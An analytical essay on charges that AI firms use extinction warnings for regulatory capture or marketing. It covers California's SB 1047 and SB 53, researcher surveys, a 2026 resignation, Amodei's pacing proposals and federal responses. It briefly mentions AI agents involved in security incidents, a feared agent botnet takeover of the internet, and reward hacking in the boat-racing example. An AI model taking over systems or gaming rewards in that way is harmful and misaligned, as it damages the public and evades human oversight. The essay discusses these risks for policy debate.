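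On 14 October 2025, Trump's AI advisor David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), Amodei said he strongly agreed with Vice President Vance about getting the most out of AI in areas such as medicine.

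In January 2026 Sacks made a broader argument at the World Economic Forum in Davos, calling the gloomy view of AI a "self-inflicted injury" (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). He cited a survey in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI would do more good than harm. He feared that American pessimism would lead to overregulation, with perhaps 1,200 different state laws, and that the country could then lose the AI race to China.

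The survey shows that Americans are more pessimistic, but it doesn't show that talk of extinction made them so, or that their pessimism slows down American companies, which still make the most capable models. Sacks's own example was Senator Bernie Sanders's call to stop building data centres, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, wanted limits on them too. People can object to a data centre near their town without having any view about superintelligence.

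Sacks's two arguments also conflict. If fear of AI turns the public against data centres, Anthropic suffers too, since it needs enormous numbers of chips. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks repeated the capture charge the following August, while another critic blamed Amodei for the public hostility that was making business difficult for AI companies. Anthropic could still benefit if new rules hurt its competitors more than the hostility hurt Anthropic. So whether the capture charge holds depends on what the rules require and who has to follow them.

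### Two California bills

California is the best place to check, because its legislature passed two bills on catastrophic AI risk within about a year. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both.

SB 1047, the 2024 bill, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. It required developers to have a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely before training began, and to hire outside auditors every year from 2026. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on vital infrastructure. If a violation caused harm, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model.

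Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments that would weaken it, got several of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it said it wasn't certain. Elon Musk supported the bill, which would also have applied to his company xAI. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how they were used, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

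Most of the large AI companies fought SB 1047, and the one that had issued the most warnings asked legislators to soften it. A large company that wanted to use fear to burden its rivals would have had good reason to support the bill, which was demanding and expensive to follow and which its supporters justified by the risk of catastrophe.

Newsom signed the second bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, two weeks before Sacks's post. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. The law relies on disclosure and contains no general ban on releasing dangerous models. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services,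 and employees who report dangers get legal protection. According to a California Assembly committee, an earlier draft also required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

PolicyRisk's *SB 53* explains that the law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that a developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had over $500 million in revenue the year before. According to The Decoder, Amodei defended the bill partly by saying it would affect only companies above that revenue threshold. That is nearly right, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short report on a new model, covering such things as its release date, intended uses and restrictions.

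Very few start-ups will have to write even that report. A leading AI chip of 2024 performed perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so reaching the threshold took about

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or roughly 70 million chip-hours.

At $2 an hour, that comes to about $140 million for one training run. The price will fall as chips improve, and the fixed threshold will then cover smaller companies. To account for this, the law requires a state agency to review the definitions every year from 2027.

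### Whether the rules favour large companies

Regulatory capture usually works through fixed costs. A $2 million safety assessment takes 4 per cent of revenue from a company that earns $50 million, but 0.02 per cent from one that earns $10 billion, so the same rule can ruin the small company while barely affecting the big one. SB 53 reverses this pattern by exempting small companies from the expensive duties. According to Fortune, the strategy Sacks had in mind was to use fear to get strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow, which would shut out start-ups and openly available models. But SB 53 isn't strict, and Google and OpenAI can follow it as easily as Anthropic can.

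Anthropic did gain from SB 53. It had published a safety policy of this kind since 2023, so the law required little new work from it and more from large rivals that had disclosed less. The company also got credit for supporting regulation. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reports that it was the first large AI company to endorse the bill. The others didn't follow. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had accepted certain European or federal arrangements, technology trade groups opposed the bill, and The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI used legal threats against some of the bill's supporters.

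"Principally responsible" is also hard to defend, at least for California. The California Legislature's bill analysis (2025) lists three advocacy groups as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, weeks before Newsom signed it. Its support may have helped persuade the governor to sign, but Wiener was trying to pass such a law before Anthropic had a position on one.

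Sacks could reply that light rules lead to heavier ones. That does happen, and the people who asked for audits may well ask again. According to Longterm Wiki, a 2025 paper in *AI & Society* argues that AI safety rules are especially easy for powerful companies to capture. But a prediction about future laws needs its own evidence, and California's two bills are evidence against it. SB 53 had lighter rules than the earlier SB 1047 and more explicit protection for small companies.

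Regulatory capture can also happen without anyone planning it. In Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), Matthew Petti argues that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that make AI less transparent and more consolidated. If officials think a model is too dangerous for the public, they may let a few trusted companies keep it, which benefits those companies. Petti's argument applies best to secret testing agreements and limits on who may use a model. It raises a more serious worry than the one about SB 53, which requires companies to disclose more.

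### Extinction as a sales pitch

The marketing version of the charge is that warnings help sell AI, even if they lead to no laws. Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, put it this way in October 2026, after a new round of warnings from AI researchers: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), he argues that AI companies have spent so much money that they have to convince investors and customers that they are selling the most powerful technology in history. An extinction warning helps them do that. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

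Serazio thinks a warning about AI is part of the sales pitch whether or not the speaker intends it. He doesn't accuse anyone of lying, and he thinks the risks and rewards can both be real. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog, quotes Sam Altman as predicting both around the time of OpenAI's founding, when he said AI would probably destroy the world, though people would build "great companies" before it did.

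Serazio's own research counts against his argument. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that they emphasised entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The companies evidently don't think customers want to hear about extinction when choosing software, and Serazio himself calls AI deeply unpopular. Warnings may appeal more to investors, who buy a share of whatever the technology becomes. To test whether warnings work as marketing, someone could check whether the companies' valuations or sales rise more after a prominent warning than those of AI companies that don't give warnings, but Serazio doesn't make this comparison.

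The science writer Philip Ball makes a different argument in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published the same week. He thinks the industry has taught the public to regard its engineers as geniuses who make things nobody else can understand. Journalists then assume those engineers must know best whether AI will kill everyone. In his view, the companies have promoted this myth so successfully that they now seem to believe it. So Ball can accept that the warnings are sincere and still say the industry imposed them on everyone else.

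Ball is right that knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an expert on how societies cope with powerful technologies, and interviewers rarely ask about the difference. But the AI industry didn't invent these warnings. Ball mentions Nick Bostrom's book and Stephen Hawking's warnings from 2014, and both men worked at universities. Turing, Wiener and Good gave much the same warnings decades before there was an AI industry to promote.

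### Alexander's reply

Alexander, a psychiatrist who has written about AI risk for many years, answered the cynics on 15 October 2026. He considered all the stories about corporate plots "clearly false". He argued that experts with no company to promote are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the plots would be "incredibly dumb" if real.

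Alexander's main evidence for the first reason is a survey by AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project. The 1,580 researchers who answered it in 2024 had published at leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. Alexander reports that over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and that 72 per cent wanted safety research to be given higher priority.

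Those numbers fit the previous survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the wording of the question. Most respondents (68 per cent) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48 per cent of those optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more.

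Worried people may be more likely to fill in a survey about AI, and only 15 per cent of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part. If everyone who ignored the invitation thought the risk was below 10 per cent, the share of researchers who put it at 10 per cent or more would be only about 6 to 8 per cent. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to reject that extreme assumption. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, not its risks, and about 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had hardly ever thought about the social effects of superhuman machines gave a median risk of 5 per cent, the same as the whole group.

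The FAQ also contains evidence that Alexander didn't use. AI Impacts ran its first survey in 2016, when OpenAI was a few months old and Anthropic didn't exist. Researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was the same then as in 2023. If company marketing had created their worries, the estimate should have risen as the companies grew.

Still, "just as concerned" is a slight overstatement. The 2023 median was 5 per cent on most versions of the question, well below the figures that the best-known people give, such as Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 50 per cent. Alexander also counts Hinton as unaffiliated, although he left Google only in 2023, after a decade there. Yoshua Bengio, who spent his career at a university, is a better example. The survey does show that a large number of researchers with nothing to sell consider extinction a serious possibility, though Grace rightly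 doesn't treat their numbers as reliable forecasts. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) also reports a more recent poll in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned want to slow or stop frontier development.

Alexander's second reason rests largely on a 62-page record of a discussion on 27 October 2013, in which Amodei debated strategy for dealing with dangerous AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Amodei didn't work in technology then, and OpenAI wouldn't be founded for another two years. Nobody has suggested a commercial motive for that conversation. Clark's boat-racing example dates from 2016, when OpenAI was still a non-profit with no product. This is strong evidence that Amodei and Clark didn't make up their fears to sell Claude, but it doesn't rule out that commercial interest has since influenced how often, how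 loudly or in what terms they have expressed them.

The third reason is the weakest, because companies do pursue foolish strategies. But the strategy would be risky, because officials convinced that a company's products are dangerous may act against them. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. Whatever prompted that order, a company that used fear as advertising would have to expect similar treatment.

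### Sincere people who profit

Alexander's evidence is mostly about sincerity, and on that he is convincing. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, sided with Sacks's critics on this point. He judged from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator who wants AI development to stop. Shapira accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincerely worried but thinks the company makes everyone else's work on AI look acceptable, because people assume that if careful experts are building it, the problem must be solvable.

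If the founders sincerely believe their product might kill everyone, building it is much harder to excuse than advertising an ordinary product with exaggerated warnings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, says that people with this belief should stop building and tell others to stop, unless they have an extremely good reason not to. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a similar complaint in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He thinks that even the most thoughtful plan for safety-minded companies to stay ahead amounts in practice to the same race as the openly aggressive plan.

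Whatever the founders believe, their shares are worth more if people think AI is powerful, and some of the rules they support cost them less than they cost others. Clark has been more open about this than most. In *Import AI 477* (2026), he describes himself as both a narrator of what is happening in AI and one of the people causing it, and says he tries to be clear about his own "culpability". Sacks and his allies also have financial interests, since investors in start-ups gain from light regulation. Nearly everyone in this debate has a financial interest, but that alone does not make their arguments wrong.

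None of this settles whether the warnings are true. A locksmith who warns about burglars profits from the warning and may believe it completely, but the number of burglars depends on neither. Profit does affect how much an outsider can learn from the warning. Suppose that someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is as dangerous as Amodei fears. Suppose also that Amodei would warn the public with 90 per cent probability if the danger were real, and with 30 per cent probability if it weren't. After hearing the warning, that person should raise the estimate to

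(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25 per cent.

If money would make Amodei 90 per cent likely to give the warning in either case, the same calculation leaves the estimate at 10 per cent. So a critic who proves that a warning is pure marketing has shown that people should ignore it, but needs evidence about AI itself to bring the estimate below 10 per cent.

Warnings from researchers who give up money to make them are more informative. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although Alexander says this could have cost him $2 million in shares. His refusal is good evidence that he meant what he said, though sincere people are often mistaken. Test results that outsiders can check are better evidence still, because nobody has to trust the person reporting them. Clark asked the public to demand such information, and SB 53 now requires some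 of it. But the companies write the reports themselves, and California doesn't require anyone independent to check them, because legislators removed the audit requirement.

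## The warnings of September 2026 and the three months after

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives".

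Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon's argument was narrower than the headlines. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure on it, though he didn't call it fake. Researchers who see the hazards carry on anyway, he argued, because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. Altman and Musk had reasoned about Google in much the same way in 2015, eleven years before Coxon described that reasoning from an employee's perspective. He also thought that private companies shouldn't make this decision alone.

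Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that he also judged current models low-risk.

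Those judgements are consistent if nearly all the danger comes from later systems. A 10 per cent risk over ten years would be about 1 per cent a year if spread evenly (1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105), but Hubinger evidently doesn't spread it evenly. If the risk depends on how capable AI becomes rather than on the date, slowing down postpones the danger and gives people time to find the missing plan. His figure is a personal estimate, about double the 5 per cent median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which didn't limit the question to ten years.

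*We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, but his post had 142 million views within about a day and a half. VandeHei and Allen add that Dario Amodei and others had been giving them similar warnings for years. But AI agents at several companies had been involved in security incidents over the summer, so people already had a reason to believe the warning in September.

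The first statements from members of Congress came by the next afternoon and were clearly linked to the warning. Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for a way to switch AI off, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed banning superintelligence, arranged a briefing for senators. Senator Ted Cruz's response is better evidence of the post's effect, because he had been among the loudest voices for beating China in AI. The Texas Republican now called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. Don Beyer, a Democratic representative from Virginia, hoped that "warnings like these" would persuade colleagues to regulate AI broadly and quickly.

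### Amodei's case for slowing down

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly, though progress would still seem fast. Under his proposal, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He called this pacing, and said it didn't mean halting training.

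He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the summer's incidents. They had done little damage, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

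Coxon's resignation was not among the reasons, and Amodei's idea was at least two months old. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories wanted the option of gaining time and said that no company or country could easily slow down alone. Coxon may have influenced when Amodei published, but Amodei's company had already been discussing the subject, and Jared Kaplan, one of its co-founders, had signed the July statement.

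Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023. He thought the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control, so studying them was like doing experiments on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He wrote that researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong. He believed that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

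This is a reasonable reply to the pause letter, but it covers only laboratory research. Governments could have spent the years after 2023 working out how to verify a slowdown, which doesn't require a model capable of deception. The July signatories complained that the tools for verification still didn't exist.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This step needs help from governments because competitors who agree to hold back may break antitrust law. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian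 ones, and take seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei's rivals quickly agreed with him. Musk posted that he was right, and Altman promised outside evaluators the same employee-level access at OpenAI, according to 凤凰网's *AI三大死敌罕见联手* (2026), a Chinese news report. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already supported having the ability to slow down, as one of the July signatories noted. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. This went further than 2023, when the heads of three of them had agreed only that extinction was worth worrying about. Nobody had yet said how much slower the pace should be or who would check that the laboratories kept to it.

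### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who has spent years critiquing the manifestos of technology executives, thinks Amodei is the wrong person to decide. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he says, but thinks he puts commercial ambition ahead of those beliefs whenever they conflict. He writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, and that the company can revise it when it becomes inconvenient.

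Karpf's best argument is that the evaluators would not be independent. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that the law requires those supervisors, and that banks fear the fines. An evaluator at Anthropic would sit beside people with the same skills, in a company that advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If Anthropic's backers pay evaluators equally well, the evaluators depend on those backers. If evaluators earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. Karpf thinks the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse.

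Karpf's claim that Amodei wants people to trust the industry to regulate itself is weaker. In the September essay, Amodei asks governments to require the same access at other companies, and in June he already wanted mandatory testing for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). But Karpf's point about pay would still apply under such a law, because evaluators need an employer who doesn't depend on the company they inspect, and an access requirement doesn't provide one.

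Whether the plan favours Anthropic depends on the step. Karpf says Anthropic is winning the race. If so, a limit that held every company to the same pace would tend to preserve its lead. Admitting evaluators before anyone else has to puts Anthropic at a disadvantage, because it gives up some secrecy that its rivals keep.

Yoshua Bengio went further than Karpf. On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he urged safety-minded staff to leave, as Coxon had. This is good advice if careful employees mostly make a reckless project look respectable, as critics of Anthropic have long argued, but bad advice if they prevent mistakes that their replacements would miss.

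Both effects are real, and they probably change as more people leave. Coxon's departure drew enormous attention partly because it was unusual, and a twentieth resignation would draw much less. Each departure also removes someone with inside knowledge. VandeHei and Allen note that the companies work with new models weeks before anyone else sees them. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence was credible because he was in charge of making one. But a company that expected to lose most of its safety staff at once would have a strong reason to negotiate with them. Bengio's advice therefore works much better when staff threaten to leave together than when they resign one at a time.

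### Whether the alarm was irresponsible

Other critics thought the companies were frightening people for no good reason. Andrew Sharp, a writer and podcaster, concedes that anxiety about AI is rational but calls the ten days after Coxon's post absurd. In *Some of All Fears* (Sharp, 2026), he says the public should treat frontier AI researchers as fringe activists, who are sometimes right and often wrong. He describes them as ideologues with high IQs and little experience of life outside their industry. He thinks millions of busy people are "understandably freaked out" by claims they have no time to check.

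Sharp gives several reasons for calm: biological weapons are hard to make in practice, several people must act before a state can launch a nuclear missile, and banks keep backup records on machines with no network connection. He also lists earlier alarms, including one from 2019, when Amodei and others at OpenAI thought GPT-2, a weak model by today's standards, was too dangerous to release. He objects most strongly to the assumption that people will be powerless to respond.

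The safeguards are a good reason to doubt that one clever program could end the world within hours. However, they exist because people took frightening possibilities seriously. Banks disconnected their backups in case an attacker destroyed the originals, and governments required several people to approve a launch in case one of them was mad or mistaken. Sharp's examples suggest that worrying about a disaster in advance can be very useful, which is roughly what Hans Jonas thought.

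Sharp also calls the fears vague and unfalsifiable. That criticism fits Hubinger's estimate, because no single outcome can show that a 10 per cent chance was wrong. It applies less to Amodei's worry about a botnet, which he expected six to twelve months after his essay, between March and September 2027. But Amodei wrote only that agents "could be capable" of the attack, so if nothing happens he can still say that they were capable and that the guardrails held. Evaluators could settle whether the agents were capable by testing them on a closed network. The promise of outside access is therefore valuable to sceptics too, provided the evaluators can publish what they find.

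Albergotti's milder complaint, published the day before Amodei's essay, was that extinction warnings hide the risk of economic and social upheaval. Amodei lists serious economic disruption among the main risks, so the complaint applies less to him than to readers who remember only the part about extinction. VandeHei and Allen also report that until September most of the backlash against AI had been about lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres, so people had evidently noticed those harms first.

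### What Washington did before the warnings

The federal government had begun restricting frontier models three months earlier. In 2025 the Trump administration had favoured a hands-off policy, and its action plan that July described a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release.

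Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that what followed the order amounts to licensing in practice, although the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic couldn't restore until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to.

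The toughest federal restriction on a model's release that year therefore came 88 days before Coxon's post, so the September warnings can't have caused it. They can't have prompted the companies' interest in regulation either, because OpenAI had published its own blueprint in early June. It called for strengthening CAISI, the federal body that tests frontier models, and for having CAISI measure recursive self-improvement. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a reviewer complained that the blueprint presented a sequence of steps as a list of obligations and left out the steps' prerequisites.

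Like later promises, the June framework also has the weakness that outsiders cannot tell what the government tests for, or what result would lead it to hold back a model. In November The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), that officials would not release details of how the framework works.

### From "hoax" to guardrails

Trump at first dismissed the September warnings. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Fifteen days later he hosted the heads of the main AI companies at the White House to sign a safety agreement.

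OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Despite its name, the accord covers more than machines that surpass the best humans, because Trump ordered the federal government that same day to say "Super Intelligence" wherever it used to say "AI". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord is one page long and calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

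Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. The executive order about vocabulary was the only document from that day that officials had to obey. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

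The accord partly repeats a promise of outside testing that the companies made to the Biden White House in July 2023, but it extends that promise from finished models to their internal controls and leaves room for future laws. Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures, which had also prompted Amodei to write. If Basu is right, the accord might have followed those failures without any resignation or essay, though the warnings probably made it harder for the president to keep calling the danger a hoax.

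On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). Early in November he told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

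Trump's position had moved, but not far. In September he denied there was a danger, and by November he accepted there was one and wanted companies to manage it. Someone with this view can support evaluators, hotlines and voluntary audits and still veto every bill.

### Talks with China

The September essay's third step was coordination with authoritarian governments, and some of it happened quickly. After Trump hosted Xi Jinping that month, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a hotline for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei later praised the hotline. Governments spend months preparing a state visit, so an essay published the same month probably had little to do with the announcement.

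The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

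A hotline is a modest step, but it can work without trust because each side has its own reasons to want to know about the other's accidents. Limits on how fast AI improves would be much harder to agree on. Each government would have to check what the other was training, and neither has described a way to do that.

### Three proposals in Congress

By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

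The proposals differ in how early the government could step in. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would turn the informal practice of June into law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

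The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing Karpf's criticism, because its evaluators would work for the government and a company couldn't send them away. It is also the only one of the three that could impose pacing by law, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in the summer of 2028, about a year after the period when Amodei fears agents could take over the internet. The delay makes sense for the evaluators, because officials need time to hire people who understand the technology. It makes less sense for the emergency power to block a model, since the government evidently improvised one in June.

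The warnings may have helped these proposals, but the ideas are older. California's vetoed SB 1047 already included audits and limits on release. That autumn, more members of Congress were willing to say they wanted such measures.

### What the companies offered

On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He wants the law to set minimum standards that states can exceed in most areas, and he doesn't want it to shield companies from lawsuits when they are careless.

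He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are large, and that people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't. Hubinger had written in September that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. The two statements don't quite contradict each other, since someone can believe a problem is soluble without knowing the solution, but they leave open what evidence would persuade Anthropic to stop.

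Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants much more caution, agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability but not about Anthropic's strategy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic races towards superintelligence to set a good example, and so encourages others to copy both the example and the racing. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company can set an example without leading, though he thinks that works less well. Mowshowitz thinks the second concession removes much of the reason to lead.

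Anthropic also took some steps alone. It had begun working with embedded evaluators, and it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on improving future ones. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the company wanted the time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy to run it. He said no security incident had prompted the delay.

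The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal, which The Next Web described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). AI laboratories would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. That is a striking statement from two men who were so anxious to beat Google in 2015 and 2017. But the proposal commits OpenAI to nothing until others agree, and it depends heavily on who decides which safeguards are adequate.

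A limit also needs a measurement. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. For a text of N words, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th word before seeing it. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a model that gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4. Lower is better. The appeal is that it produces a single number, requires no judges, and improves fairly smoothly as companies train larger models on more data.

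Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks.

The last objection seems the most serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at writing software or running experiments while hardly improving its prediction of ordinary text, so a company could stay under the limit while its models keep gaining dangerous abilities. It would also rely more on the kind of training that went wrong in Jack Clark's boat-racing example. A better limit would probably combine several measurements, including direct tests of how much research a model can do unaided.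 Kaplan and Pachocki had both signed the July statement asking for tools to slow AI down. Five months later their companies were arguing in public about how one of those tools should work, which is some progress even though they haven't agreed.

### Whether any company slowed down

By early December only Anthropic had reported a specific delay, of six weeks. Amodei called that "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and it is nearly half of a three-month lead. In September he had said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is about a ninth of one year.

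For a rough estimate of the waiting period's effect, suppose a company finishes a frontier model every 90 days and can't start on the next until it has the newest one to help. A wait of w days lengthens each cycle to 90 + w days, so the company works at 90 ÷ (90 + w) of its former pace. With a 14-day wait, that is 87 per cent. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter that draws on a Reuters report. A wait of that length would reduce the company's pace to between 60 and 50 per cent of what it was.

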